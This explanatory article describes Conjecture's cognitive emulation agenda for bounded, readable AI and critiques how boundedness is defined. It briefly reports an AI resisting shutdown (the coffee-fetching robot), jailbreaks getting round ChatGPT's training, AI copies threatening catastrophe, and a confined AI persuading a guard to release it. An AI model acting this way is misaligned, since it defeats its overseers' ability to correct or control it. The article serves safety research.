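# Conjecture's cognitive emulation agenda for bounded, humanlike AI

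## Conjecture and the problem the agenda was meant to solve

Cognitive emulation (CoEm) is a programme for designing AI systems that solve problems in humanlike steps a person can check, and whose abilities stay within known limits. A system of this kind is also called a CoEm. Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, announced the programme in February 2023 in a blog post titled *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal*. Its stated goal was "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs". A bounded system is one whose developers can say in advance what it cannot do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Conjecture made the proposal in reaction to how AI companies build their systems.

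### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. The input, turned into numbers, passes through many layers of simple arithmetic with these weights, and the result of the last layer is the output. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them, so nobody chooses them by hand. In each training step, the software runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the "loss"), works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and makes that change. The step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L(θ) is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the step size. This procedure, called gradient descent, is repeated over an enormous number of examples.

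A large language model is a neural network trained on text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. The training loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. Developers usually follow this "pretraining" with fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the model towards answers that human raters prefer. In a footnote to the proposal, Conjecture summed up the recipe as "big pretrained models + finetuning + RL + other junk".

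Nobody writes down how the finished model should solve a problem. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) describes AI programs as "grown" more than "written", and compares them to the human genome. A laboratory can sequence a whole genome and recognise a few mutations with known effects, but most of the sequence remains unintelligible. Similarly, anyone who has a model's weights can read every number, but can learn almost nothing from them about how the model works.

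This also makes models hard to test. Leahy and Alfour retell a former Oracle employee's account of the company's database, which has millions of lines of code so tangled that engineers have to run millions of tests, over days, whenever they change one line. Those engineers can still test one piece of the code alone, but a neural network has no such pieces. Its developers have to rely on broad evaluations of the whole model, and fixing one failure often causes another. Developers also don't know beforehand what a new model will be able to do. Users were still discovering new abilities in the language model GPT-3 more than two years after OpenAI released it in 2020.

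Interpretability research tries to work out what a network computes by studying its weights and internal activity. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, aims to reverse-engineer the network into parts and steps. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains that researchers have the advantage of seeing every simulated neuron, every connection, and which neurons become active when the model answers a question. In June 2023 Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, still thought very little of the results. In an interview for the podcast Clearer Thinking, *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), he said that people have "no idea" how these systems work, then amended this to "basically no idea" when the host objected. That judgement is now somewhat dated. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, reports very rapid technical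 innovation and a fast-growing number of successes, though also considerable continuing scepticism from outside the field.

### Agents and alignment

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only returns an answer. Leahy's example was AutoGPT, a program from 2023 that runs OpenAI's model GPT-4 in a loop. The user types in a goal. The program prompts the model for a list of tasks, then for how to carry out the first one. If the model responds with a web search, the program runs the search and includes the results when it prompts the model for the next step. It can also open links, run code and store notes in a long-term memory. By default a person approves each command, but a "continuous mode" removes this check. The early version Leahy tried came with the example goal of making as much money as possible.

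Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people want. Leahy used a demanding definition, under which an aligned system reliably does what its user wants even when the user makes a mistake in asking. He illustrated the difficulty with an old example from the field. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee quickly has a reason to stop its owner from pressing the off switch, even if it has no fear or will to live, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

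Leahy granted that a clever enough machine might know what its owner meant, but argued that this would not ensure it acted accordingly. ChatGPT can explain well what its makers intended, yet a "jailbreak" prompt, worded to get round its training, will still produce the behaviour they tried to prevent. Since nobody can read the weights, he saw no way to tell how a system would behave except to try it. A business may accept that uncertainty in a chatbot that occasionally insults a customer, but Leahy thought it unacceptable in a powerful agent that writes code and acts on the internet.

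### The company before 2023

Conjecture formed in March 2022 with three founders, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, and five early employees. Leahy and Black had also helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that formed on the chat platform Discord in 2020 to build an open version of GPT-3. By February 2022 it had released GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model with 20 billion weights. Most of Conjecture's first staff came from EleutherAI or had been independent researchers, so the company began with people who had trained large models.

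In its launch announcement, Conjecture (2022) listed venture backers including Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, investor Daniel Gross, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Sam Bankman-Fried and Arthur Breitman. It chose to be a for-profit company with products on the market because it expected to raise money faster, and the founders kept complete control. It also adopted a rule of non-disclosure by default, which required an internal review of all research for "infohazards", meaning information that could do harm if it spread. This rule is relevant to CoEm because Conjecture later withheld most of the agenda's technical detail.

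Conjecture's first research agenda was to study the prevailing kind of AI model, because the company expected the first AGI to come out of modern machine learning. It subscribed to the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger models with more data and computing power will keep becoming more capable. In their theoretical work, its researchers proposed thinking of a GPT-like model as a simulator, which continues a text in the manner of whatever character or process would plausibly have produced it and has no goals of its own. They called these characters and processes "simulacra". Another line of work covered the history and philosophy of alignment research.

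The interpretability team worked on polysemanticity, which means that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers cannot assign it one meaning. The team proposed studying polytopes instead of individual neurons. Polytopes are regions of the network's internal space within which the network behaves like one linear function, and the team found that they mixed meanings less than single neurons did. Conjecture also worked on sparse autoencoders, which translate a network's activity into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Other laboratories later adopted this technique widely.

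In *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022), Conjecture conceded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It judged interpretability research by whether it let anyone do something new, and by that standard called the practical use of its polytope work "negligible". The simulators post had been popular, but experienced alignment researchers had not found it helpful. Refine, an incubator for new researchers, had failed to generate radically different research agendas. Conjecture acknowledged that this was a severe standard for eight months' work by a new company, but it was looking for results that plainly worked and had none. With limited money, it decided to concentrate on a single agenda.

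### Avoiding the alignment problem

*AGI in sight* (2023), which Conjecture published a week before the CoEm proposal, gives the clearest account of the reasons for the agenda. The company put a "significant probability" on AGI within five years. It knew of no way to make language models truthful or to predict their abilities, and it saw the large laboratories racing one another. It had no hope of a full solution to alignment any time soon, and thought narrower problems with quicker feedback were more promising, such as keeping AI systems bounded.

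Conjecture also came to believe that even perfect interpretability, the focus of its earlier work, would not solve the problem alone, because an advanced system does more and more of its thinking outside the network as it interacts with the world. For example, when an agent keeps notes and runs code, part of its reasoning is in the notes and the code. Conjecture thought further RLHF and fine-tuning would not be enough either, since they don't address deception. The company listed these points as likely sources of disagreement and did not argue them at length. But they explain why a group of interpretability researchers turned to design, since if inspecting a finished model cannot make it safe, the remaining option is to build a different kind of system.

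Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (July 2023) lists what the alternative was meant to exclude: unlimited scaling of a central model, autonomous agents or swarms of them, big black boxes, and end-to-end training of a system's whole behaviour by a process that nobody understands. Conjecture planned instead to build a collection of smaller components, use language models sparingly, and keep a person in the loop. Each exclusion removes something that makes alignment hard. For example, if a system pursues no goals of its own, its owner has less reason to worry about what those goals might be.

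Leahy said that CoEm "does not give you alignment". He told Clearer Thinking that he did not know how to build an aligned system, or even where to start. CoEm was meant to gain time. Conjecture hoped that bounded systems could do much of the research that a real solution requires, and so help humanity through what it called the "acute risk period" before anyone deploys an AGI. The plan leaves the alignment problem for more powerful systems unsolved, and it works only if bounded systems are good enough at research to help with it. It is also in some tension with the company's earlier outlook. If scaling makes models capable, as Conjecture believed in 2022, then a design that avoids scaling gives up the most reliable source of capability. The company conceded that its path to AGI was the slower one.

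### Emulation without a brain

Conjecture wanted "logical" emulation, which reproduces what a human thought process does and leaves open whether a neural network or ordinary code carries it out. This is close to the usual sense of the word in computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old one's programs without copying its circuits. Conjecture had no interest in simulating neurons, but the name invites confusion with an older idea, whole-brain emulation or "uploading", in which engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. The economist Robin Hanson calls the result an "em".

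Uploads and CoEms also offer different grounds for trust. People who consider uploads a relatively safe route to AGI trust the copying process. They expect an upload made from a faithful scan to act as the person would have, even though it is as hard to understand as the original brain. A CoEm isn't copied from a person, and Conjecture wanted people to trust it because they could understand how it works. This demands more of the engineers, because one good argument that the copying works would cover everything in an upload, while a CoEm is trustworthy only to the extent that someone has actually understood its parts.

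Conjecture expected that emotions, values and desires could largely be "factored out" of humanlike reasoning, leaving a system that people can apply to one task after another. An upload, by contrast, would include the whole person, with moods, loyalties and a wish to go on living, so Leahy warned against picturing a person in a box. The proposal depends heavily on this separation but contains no evidence that it is possible. Conjecture argued for imitating human minds because people have long experience of how human thinking goes wrong and how to limit the damage. It did not claim that human minds are inherently safe.

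### Predecessors and sources

Conjecture did not claim to have invented the ideas in the proposal, only to have combined them. It named Chris Olah, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, and the research organisation Ought as proponents of similar ideas, along with, "to a certain degree", the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Paul Christiano and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It did not specify which ideas came from whom.

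The public record of the agenda is small. Conjecture announced in the proposal itself that it would share few technical details, because other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Two weeks later Orpheus16 and NicholasKees (2023), in *Questions about Conjecure's CoEm proposal*, asked for more. Leahy replied that a follow-up post would come within a couple of weeks, and a later commenter was still asking whether he planned to write it. Knowledge of CoEm rests mainly on these documents:

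- The proposal of February 2023, in which Conjecture introduced the name, the aims and the contrast with uploads.
- The introduction of July 2023, a short page in which Conjecture presented CoEm to prospective users as well as to people worried about AI risk.
- Leahy's interviews of 2023. The conversation with Clearer Thinking in June has the fullest explanation of how a CoEm should justify its results. Future of Life Institute's *Connor Leahy on AGI and Cognitive Emulation* (2023), from April, covers "magic" in machine learning, analogies for CoEm and the demand for humanlike AI.
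- The roadmap of December 2024, in which Leahy and Alfour recast the programme as "cognitive software".

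## What it means for a system to be bounded

Boundedness was the main safety property Conjecture wanted from a CoEm, but the company never settled on one definition. In its statements from 2023 and 2024, the word covers limits on what a system can do, how it works and what its developers know about it. Conjecture said much less about how fast a CoEm might run and how many copies might run at once, which several early readers asked about.

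### The definitions, 2023 to 2025

The goal that Conjecture set in February 2023, "predictably boundable systems", is weaker than "bounded systems" would have been. A boundable system is one that somebody can limit, and the limit may not be built in. A footnote supports this reading. Where the main text describes CoEms as designs that "limit" systems from entering dangerous regimes of intelligence, the footnote changes this to "allow the user to limit". The proposal closes with five properties that a finished CoEm should have:

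1. It consists of machine-learning and computational building blocks that people can understand, discover and implement.
2. It contains little enough Magic for its developers to put bounds on its possible consequences and capabilities. (Magic, with a capital letter, is Conjecture's word for computation that works without anyone knowing how.)
3. Its developers understand and limit it well enough to ensure that its behaviour, properties and capabilities don't suddenly shift.
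4. It stays in a roughly human range of capabilities, and when in doubt it fails in the ways people fail.
5. It is retargetable, which means that a user can point it at many useful tasks, and it doesn't drift into dangerous behaviour as long as the user is careful.

Only the requirement that capabilities stay within the human range sets a limit that a system could exceed. The requirements about Magic and sudden shifts mostly concern what the developers know, and the one about building blocks concerns how they build the system.

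Conjecture called the familiar range of abilities the human regime and proposed a test for it. If CoEms replace the people in any scheme that relies on people, the scheme should keep working much as before. Conjecture considered this a "good litmus test" of whether a developer had built a CoEm or "just slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

Two months later, Leahy described a ceiling that a user could raise. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, a critical post from April 2023, quotes his interview with the Future of Life Institute, in which he expected that someone could make a CoEm superhumanly intelligent just by "changing variables". In that case, he said, "you're screwed". The critic presumed that these variables would be things like computing resources and the bandwidth between modules. On this account, the system's safety depends on nobody raising it above the human level.

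In June 2023 Leahy told Clearer Thinking, more plainly, that Conjecture wanted systems "as smart as humans and no smarter". The host, Spencer Greenberg, didn't understand what this could mean, because existing software was already superhuman in particular ways. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was superhuman at chess, and ChatGPT had read more than any person ever has. Leahy agreed that the phrase was poor, since its meaning depends on how one defines intelligence. He replaced it with "solves problems the way humans solve them".

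Leahy now wanted a different kind of limit. He expected a CoEm to be superhuman in some respects, for example because it wouldn't sleep or have emotional problems, but he wanted to restrict its reasoning. He argued that people use a "relatively compact, specific" way of doing science, out of many possible ones, and that engineers could confine a system to it. As evidence, he pointed out that human science already works, without steps that nobody can explain to anybody else. That is a good reason to think that human methods are enough for human-level results, but it doesn't show that they can produce nothing more. Humanity used the same methods to get from Newton's laws to nuclear weapons, given enough people and a few centuries.

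Later in the conversation, Leahy again set a limit on capability. He said a CoEm should let one person function as "1,001x AGIs" rather than turn its user into an AGI a thousand times smarter. By his test, a CoEm can't invent any technology that John von Neumann couldn't have invented. Von Neumann did major work in mathematics, quantum physics, game theory and the design of early computers. Leahy expected that some technologies are beyond even von Neumann and that they would be extremely dangerous.

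The von Neumann test has the right form for a bound because it specifies something the system cannot do, but nobody can apply it. There is no list of things von Neumann could not have invented, and what he could have invented depends on how much time, how many colleagues and which books he is allowed. The test also sets the ceiling at the top of the human range, whereas the replacement test concerns the people existing schemes employ.

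Conjecture's introduction of July 2023 defines the limit through engineering choices. For each of the four things it wanted to avoid, the company named a substitute:

- In place of uncapped scaling, it would build libraries of "human-level AI macros", or reusable automated routines, supported by efficient models with specific purposes.
- In place of autonomous agents or swarms, it would build a "meta-system" that works with a person in the loop and can produce a module for any human-level task.
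- In place of big black boxes, it would divide human reasoning into explicit parts and use the most specific module or model that can handle each.
- In place of end-to-end training of a system's behaviour, it would use gradient descent only where it is good, which is in learning about the world.

In return, developers should always have "a clear overview of the capabilities of the system". But "any human-level task" sets a high ceiling, because no single person can do every task that some human can do. A library that covered all those tasks would combine the skills of a surgeon, a patent lawyer and a naval architect, even though each module still counted as human-level.

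By December 2024 Leahy and Alfour were using "bounded" mostly for systems that people can read. They considered a system that learns to operate a computer by writing small programs and reusing them in later ones. By default, they wrote, there is "no bound on what such a system might learn or do". But they thought it would take little to make it "bounded and manageable", because its skills would be ordinary programs, which people can read and whose complexity engineers can measure. This would show developers what the system has learned, but wouldn't stop it from learning more. The roadmap even includes plans to extend the system's abilities through horizontal scaling, which adds tasks of similar difficulty, and vertical scaling, which enables it to handle harder ones. A programme with both has no fixed upper limit, so keeping the system bounded depends mostly on the developers knowing where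 its limit currently lies.

*Bounded AI might be viable*, a March 2025 post by Mateusz from the research group Convergence Analysis, defined the term by a system's effects. A Bounded AI can have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and subject to certain constraints. An AI is Unbounded if nobody can justify an upper limit low enough to rule out catastrophe. Mateusz listed CoEm as a related idea, but a Bounded AI need not be a CoEm. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, far outperforms people at this task and doesn't work as a biologist does, so it is not a CoEm. Mateusz counted it as a Bounded AI because it will not cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

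Mateusz also concluded that developers must know a domain well to bound a system's effects in it, which rules out high-risk fields that are poorly understood. Mateusz gave the example of automating alignment research, which is awkward for Conjecture because it wanted CoEms for that work. Bounded systems might still do the parts of the research that people can reliably oversee or check.

### Four limits under one word

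These definitions mix four limits, which a system can meet or fail separately.

| Limit | What it restricts | How it appears in the sources |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on ability | What the system can achieve at all | "As smart as humans and no smarter"; the von Neumann test |
| Advance knowledge | How well developers know the ceiling before they run the system | "Predictably boundable"; a "clear overview" of capabilities |
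| Restriction on method | How the system reaches its results | "Solves problems the way humans solve them" |
| Limit on speed and copies | How much work the system does in a given time | No figure; Leahy expected a CoEm to work without sleep |

Suppose a firm builds a program to check commercial leases. The program follows an experienced solicitor's checklist clause by clause, records each decision, and uses a language model only to judge whether a clause matches an item on the list. This satisfies the restriction on method. The program also stays under a human ceiling, because it does no better than the solicitor on any one lease. But it has no effective limit on speed or copies. If the firm runs 1,000 copies and each takes ten seconds per lease, together they check 360,000 leases an hour, a rate no law office matches. A large landlord could use the program to find every tenant in the country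 whose lease contains a certain loophole, a search that was never worth a solicitor's time.

Next, the firm replaces the language model with a newer one. The checklist stays the same, so the method still looks human. But the new model may detect patterns in the wording that no solicitor would, and nobody at the firm can tell beforehand whether it does. The firm has lost its advance knowledge, and possibly the ceiling, without changing the design. Slowing the program to one lease an hour restores a limit on speed, but the firm still doesn't know what the new model can do.

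Knowing in advance what a system can do doesn't make it safe by itself either, since engineers can know precisely how destructive a bomb will be. Conjecture's reasoning depends on the limits working together. The limit on how a system reasons is meant to produce the others. If a system reasons only as people do, in parts that its developers understand, then they should know what it can do, and it should be able to do only what people can. Limiting how the system reasons doesn't limit how fast it runs or how many copies of it run.

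### Fast thinkers and many copies

Under the question post by Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, a commenter asked whether an AI with human-level abilities is still within the range of human capabilities if it writes long texts in seconds, at any hour of the day. By Conjecture's replacement test, it often would not be. Suppose the organisers of a public consultation expect a few hundred letters, and one such AI sends a hundred thousand overnight. A person could have written any one of them, but the consultation still breaks down because its organisers assumed that writing takes time.

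Commenters on the original proposal pointed out that a program that thinks like one person can run as many copies at high speed. Together, the copies would be closer to a civilisation with thousands of years to plan than to a colleague.

Earlier in the Clearer Thinking interview, Leahy himself had imagined such a case, with 1,000 copies of a machine as clever as von Neumann, each reasoning ten times as fast as a person and never sleeping. Someone with a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours. Each copy would therefore do 10 × 8,760 / 2,000 = 43.8 years of full-time work a year, and the 1,000 copies together would do 43,800, though none would have to invent anything beyond von Neumann's reach. Leahy thought that 1,000 "John von Neumann sociopaths" could probably destroy the world, or at least trigger a world war. Greenberg added that the number might grow,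 since machines like these could plausibly earn a billion dollars and use it to make 100,000 more.

One possible reply, drawn from the same interview, is that the imagined machines pursue money without restraint, while a CoEm is not an agent and relies on a person for its aims. This may well be the more important difference. If so, safety comes from the system's lack of goals and the user's conduct, and limiting each copy to human-level ability contributes rather little.

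Developers could also slow a CoEm down, but one commenter on the proposal pointed out that a single humanlike mind at human speed does about as much as a new employee, and a research group can already hire people. A thousand such minds at a thousand times human speed could do far more, but they make up a different system with its own safety problems. Conjecture hoped that CoEms would "vastly" accelerate work on alignment, so it needed more than one new employee could contribute. Any safe limit would have to lie between these cases, and neither the proposal nor the July introduction suggests where.

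### The top of the human range

Even for one copy at normal speed, "human-level" is an uncertain limit because, as another commenter pointed out, nobody knows the upper bound of human ability. People were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, in which a digit's place shows whether it counts units, tens or hundreds. They then became surprisingly good at it with the same brains. So a human ability can far exceed anything people have done before. The commenter's more worrying example was persuasion, because some people can talk a guard into letting a confined AI out.

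Conjecture had partly anticipated this, because it based its case for imitating human minds on people's long experience of them. On this reading, the human regime is the range that people have seen and coped with, which ends well below the best a human mind could possibly do. This ceiling is more defensible than one set at von Neumann's level, but it leaves less room for the new science Conjecture wanted from its systems, since a research tool that stays strictly within what people have already seen is of limited use.

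Another difficulty is that an AI system can be above the human level in some abilities and below it in others. Mateusz gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which in early 2025 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play tic-tac-toe optimally. Developers of such a system would need a separate limit for each ability, which works only if abilities can vary independently. In people they are correlated, which is why psychologists speak of general intelligence, although someone with dyslexia or dyscalculia can have trouble in only one area. Mateusz leaves open whether either pattern is a good guide to AI.

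### What an understood system will later learn

Orpheus16 and NicholasKees, writing with a third author, questioned whether understanding a system is enough to predict it. Neuroscientists who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could accurately assess what the child can do now, but they could not necessarily predict what the same brain will be able to do at thirty. Developers who understand every part of an AI might face the same problem.

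Charlotte, a participant in the discussion, took the argument further. She regarded both people and advanced AIs as universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. If so, the useful question is whether a system can do a task in a reasonable time and with few enough errors, since it makes little sense to ask whether it has the capability at all. Charlotte thought that predicting how error rates fall with experience would be roughly as hard for an understandable AI as for any other.

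A modest drop in the error rate per step can greatly raise a system's success rate on a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and errors in different steps are independent. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task in 0.8^20, or about 1%, of its attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in about 12% of them, and at 99% in about 82%. Accuracy on single steps can therefore improve steadily while the system still fails the whole task almost every time, until a modest further improvement makes it usually succeed. A developer may understand all 20 steps and still misjudge when the system will be able to complete the task.

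The design that Conjecture described in July 2023 offers a partial answer. If a CoEm gains an ability only when somebody builds and adds a module, it doesn't grow up as a child does, and its developers can examine each module before adding it. The comparison with the two-year-old applies better to a network that keeps learning from experience. However, each new module can combine with all the old ones, and the developers also have to predict what those combinations will do.

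### Harmless parts and the whole they make

Suppose a system has a library of 50 small programs, and its developers have judged each one harmless. The system can chain any five of them in any order, with repeats allowed, which gives 50^5 = 312,500,000 possible sequences. Testing them all at one per second would take almost ten years. Adding a fifty-first program creates more than 32 million new sequences, and allowing a sixth step with the original 50 programs raises the total to more than 15 billion.

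Most of these sequences would do nothing useful, and very few would be dangerous. But the developers judged each program alone. A company might have good reasons to own programs that open a customer file, pick out bank details, compress text, attach it to an email and send the email, but running them in that order would leak its customers' bank details.

Sometimes the designer wants the whole system to have an ability that one of its parts lacks. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* sketches a system in which a language model sets the strategy but has deliberately not been trained on code. When it needs software, it writes a specification in plain English, and a person or a specialised model builds the program. The system can therefore program even though the model in charge cannot, and people can inspect the specification when it is handed over. Mateusz distinguishes a model's abilities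 from those of the joint system, and argues that the joint system determines the effects. Software around a model can add abilities, for example by letting it act as an agent, or remove them, for example by monitoring its reasoning for unwanted behaviour.

Leahy and Alfour acknowledged the problem in their roadmap. They wrote that adding more and more simple features almost always produces a complex system, even though one might expect the system to stay simple. They saw this as the central difficulty of horizontal scaling.

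Some limits still hold when programs are combined. If none of the 50 programs can open a network connection, and the software that chains them can't either, then no sequence, however long, can send anything over the network. Limits on access often work like this, but limits on ability generally don't. Designers can also restrict which programs may follow which. If each program's output can be passed to only five of the programs in the library, the number of five-step sequences falls to 50 × 5^4 = 31,250, and testing them all at one per second takes less than nine hours. This restriction makes the system less flexible, and a general-purpose system is useful largely because its parts combine in ways that its developers did not plan.

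### Forecasting the abilities of ordinary models

Conjecture's argument for advance knowledge was partly a comparison. In the February 2023 proposal, Conjecture claimed that developers of ordinary models have no such knowledge, because "power laws don't tell us anything about what capabilities will emerge". The power laws in question are scaling laws, which relate the loss of a language model to its size and training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the form that researchers most often use:

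L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and e is the loss that would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate a, b, α, β and e from small models and use them to predict the loss of a large one, which works well. But loss is an average over a lot of text, and a developer who wants to bound a system needs to know whether it can do particular things, such as write working malware.

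The evidence on particular tasks is mixed. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably with scale. Performance on those tasks follows the curve y = a·exp(c·x) + b, where y is the score and x measures how badly the model predicts a held-out text. Researchers can fit this curve to small models and extend it to large ones. On the other 28 tasks, results got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to use, or jumped after a long flat stretch.

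Even the predictable results could also change with the experimental setup. On CoQA, a question-answering test, models trained on one collection of text seemed to improve sooner than models trained on another, but the order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on program code instead of web text. They also compared two research projects that shared some tasks. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell with scale in one project and followed a clean curve in the other. The projects differed in details such as model architecture and the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues used data from only these two projects, and they acknowledged that better measurement methods might make forecasts more reliable.

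Some of the sudden jumps come from how researchers measure performance. In the 20-step example, the jump disappears if they count correct steps and not just finished tasks. Lourie and colleagues note that changing the metric sometimes removes a jump in this way, but that other abilities still appear abruptly.

Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* tries to forecast without assuming a fixed formula, and still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that under controlled conditions, accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute. In realistic settings, abilities that emerge suddenly, noisy measurements and differences in how developers train their models frequently break the pattern. The study therefore estimates the high end of the performance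 that developers can get from a given amount of training compute, and examines how stable this boundary is over time.

Conjecture's claim was too strong. Scaling laws help predict some abilities, and researchers have begun to estimate upper limits as well as averages. But simple curves would have misled developers on all but 18 of the 46 tasks that Lourie and colleagues examined. All these methods also require someone to think of a task and build a test for it, so they can't predict abilities that nobody is measuring, which were the kind that surprised users of GPT-3. Conjecture expected to do better by understanding a system's parts, but its proposal contains no forecast of what a CoEm would be able to do, so there are no predictions to compare with those from scaling laws.

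## How the reasoning was to be made readable

Conjecture expected to know a system's limits in advance because developers would be able to follow its reasoning. To make this possible, Conjecture had to build systems that were readable from the start.

### Chess and leaky abstractions

Conjecture wanted a CoEm to be both readable and humanlike, so that it would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Deep Blue was fairly readable, because its engineers understood its search procedure well, but it wasn't humanlike. It searched around 200 million positions a second, while a person considers a handful of moves and dismisses most of them at a glance. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess by playing against itself, is neither readable nor humanlike, because it judges positions with a neural network that nobody can read.

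Logical emulation lets engineers build each part of a thought process however they like, as long as "the abstraction over their function holds, and is not leaky". An abstraction is a description of what a component does, which lets people use it without knowing how it works inside. It leaks when something inside affects the result in a way the description leaves out. Suppose a language model serves as a component described as "decides whether a letter is a complaint". If changing the writer's surname changes the answer, the abstraction leaks, because surnames aren't part of the description.

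Conjecture would tolerate strange behaviour inside a component as long as the developers had flagged it. It wanted them to label Magic explicitly, as programmers label unsafe code in the programming language Rust. By default, Rust rejects code that might read or write the wrong part of the computer's memory. Programmers occasionally need such an operation, for instance to control hardware directly, and put it in a block labelled "unsafe". Anyone who reads the program later can see where the usual guarantee is missing and which blocks to suspect when something corrupts the memory.

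The comparison is helpful but makes CoEm look a little better than it is. Rust's compiler can enforce the rule because its designers defined exactly which operations need the `unsafe` keyword. A similar tool could find every call to a neural network, but no tool can check whether people understand a tangled piece of ordinary code. Labelling also doesn't stop errors from spreading. A mistake in an unsafe block can corrupt data elsewhere in a Rust program, and a wrong answer from a labelled model call can cause errors in every later step that uses it.

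### Using less Magic

Conjecture defined Magic as computation that people don't understand, so a computation can stop being Magic once somebody explains it, even if the computation itself hasn't changed. Most modern machine learning is Magic in this sense, and Conjecture noted that much of human intuition is too.

This makes chess an awkward example. A commenter on the proposal, a modest club player, reported looking only a few moves ahead and relying mostly on an opaque sense of which moves and positions are good. The player had developed this sense through puzzles and games and could sometimes justify its judgments afterward, but could not pass it on to anyone else. A program that was good at chess for the same reasons would contain a lot of Magic, because imitating people makes a system readable only where people's own reasoning is readable.

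Conjecture complained that AI developers usually obtain new abilities by adding Magic, that is, by putting more computing power into black boxes. It wanted them to use less Magic over time. It accepted that many useful functions would need some, and asked developers to record where they used it and why. For example, a program that sorts customers' emails by postcode and mood needs a language model only for the mood, since a few lines of code can find a postcode.

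The proposal contains no way to measure how much Magic a system has. Counting model calls would be misleading, because one call that writes an entire legal opinion hides much more than 200 calls that each answer a yes-or-no question. Orpheus16 and NicholasKees thought this rule was the core of the agenda, and found it hard to evaluate because Conjecture had barely explained how it would follow the rule.

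### The causal trace

In his interview with Clearer Thinking, Leahy imagined a user who can't write code and asks GPT-4 for a program. The program may do what the user wanted, do something else, or contain malicious code, and the user can't tell which. Leahy advised against running the program if it came from a vastly more capable model.

A finished CoEm would deliver the program together with a causal trace, which is a record of the steps that actually produced it. The user would work with it roughly like this:

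1. The user makes a request.
2. The system works on the request and records each decision, along with the evidence and reasoning that led to it.
3. The system returns the result and the record.
4. The user picks any decision and opens it, or "double-clicks" on it, to see which fact or logical step it rests on.
5. If it rests on an earlier decision, the user can open that one as well, and continue until the chain ends in something like a cited fact.

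Leahy stressed that he was talking about systems, not models. A CoEm would be software with neural networks among its parts. This makes the record feasible, because ordinary code can log what it does as it runs.

The trace in the table below is invented for illustration and doesn't come from Conjecture. In it, a clerk at a railway company has asked how much compensation a passenger should get for a late train.

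| Step | Decision | What it rests on | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fare was £48.00 | Booking record | Database lookup |
| 2 | The train was due at 14:05 and arrived at 14:52 | Timetable and arrival log | Database lookup |
| 3 | The delay was 47 minutes | Step 2 | Subtraction |
| 4 | The passenger is entitled to half the fare | Step 3 and the company's rule for delays of 30 to 59 minutes | Rule lookup |
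| 5 | The passenger travelled on this train | The passenger's letter | Language model (Magic) |
| 6 | Pay £24.00 | Steps 1, 4 and 5 | Multiplication |

If the clerk wonders why the company owes half the fare, they can open step 4 to see the rule and the length of the delay. Step 5 shows the letter, the question the software put to the language model, and the model's answer, "yes". The trace doesn't show how the model reached that answer, but it shows the clerk which document to read.

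If the clerk asked a language model to explain a payment of £24, it could produce the same six lines, and all six might be true. But suppose someone corrects the arrival log to 14:25 and runs both systems again. In the traced system, step 3 now gives 20 minutes, and the payment disappears because step 4 depends on step 3. If the language model ​chose £24 because the claim resembled others, and wrote the explanation to fit, correcting the log might not change its answer.

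Leahy pointed to a simpler sign of the same problem. If a user deletes GPT-4's explanation of something it did and asks again, the model often gives a completely different one. He argued that GPT-4 has no access to its own internal workings, so it cannot know why it does what it does.

A causal trace doesn't guarantee a correct result, but it makes it possible to find the mistake when the result is wrong. If the station clock was wrong, the company still pays the wrong amount, even though every step in the table accurately records what the system did.

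### The argument from human science

Leahy admitted that such a system sounded "horribly complicated, maybe even impossible". He thought it was possible because human science already works this way. He gave the example of the computer in front of him. He didn't really know how it worked, but an "unbroken chain of human reasoning" explained it. An engineer at Apple could explain the processor's blueprint to him, a book could teach him the physics of transistors, and he could read the operating system's source code.

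Checking everything would take far more work than anyone would normally do. But no step would be too hard for a person, because building the machine required tens of thousands of people at Apple and its suppliers to explain their parts of the work to one another. If one of them had been a black box that produced finished designs without reasons, the others could not have taught its methods or built on them.

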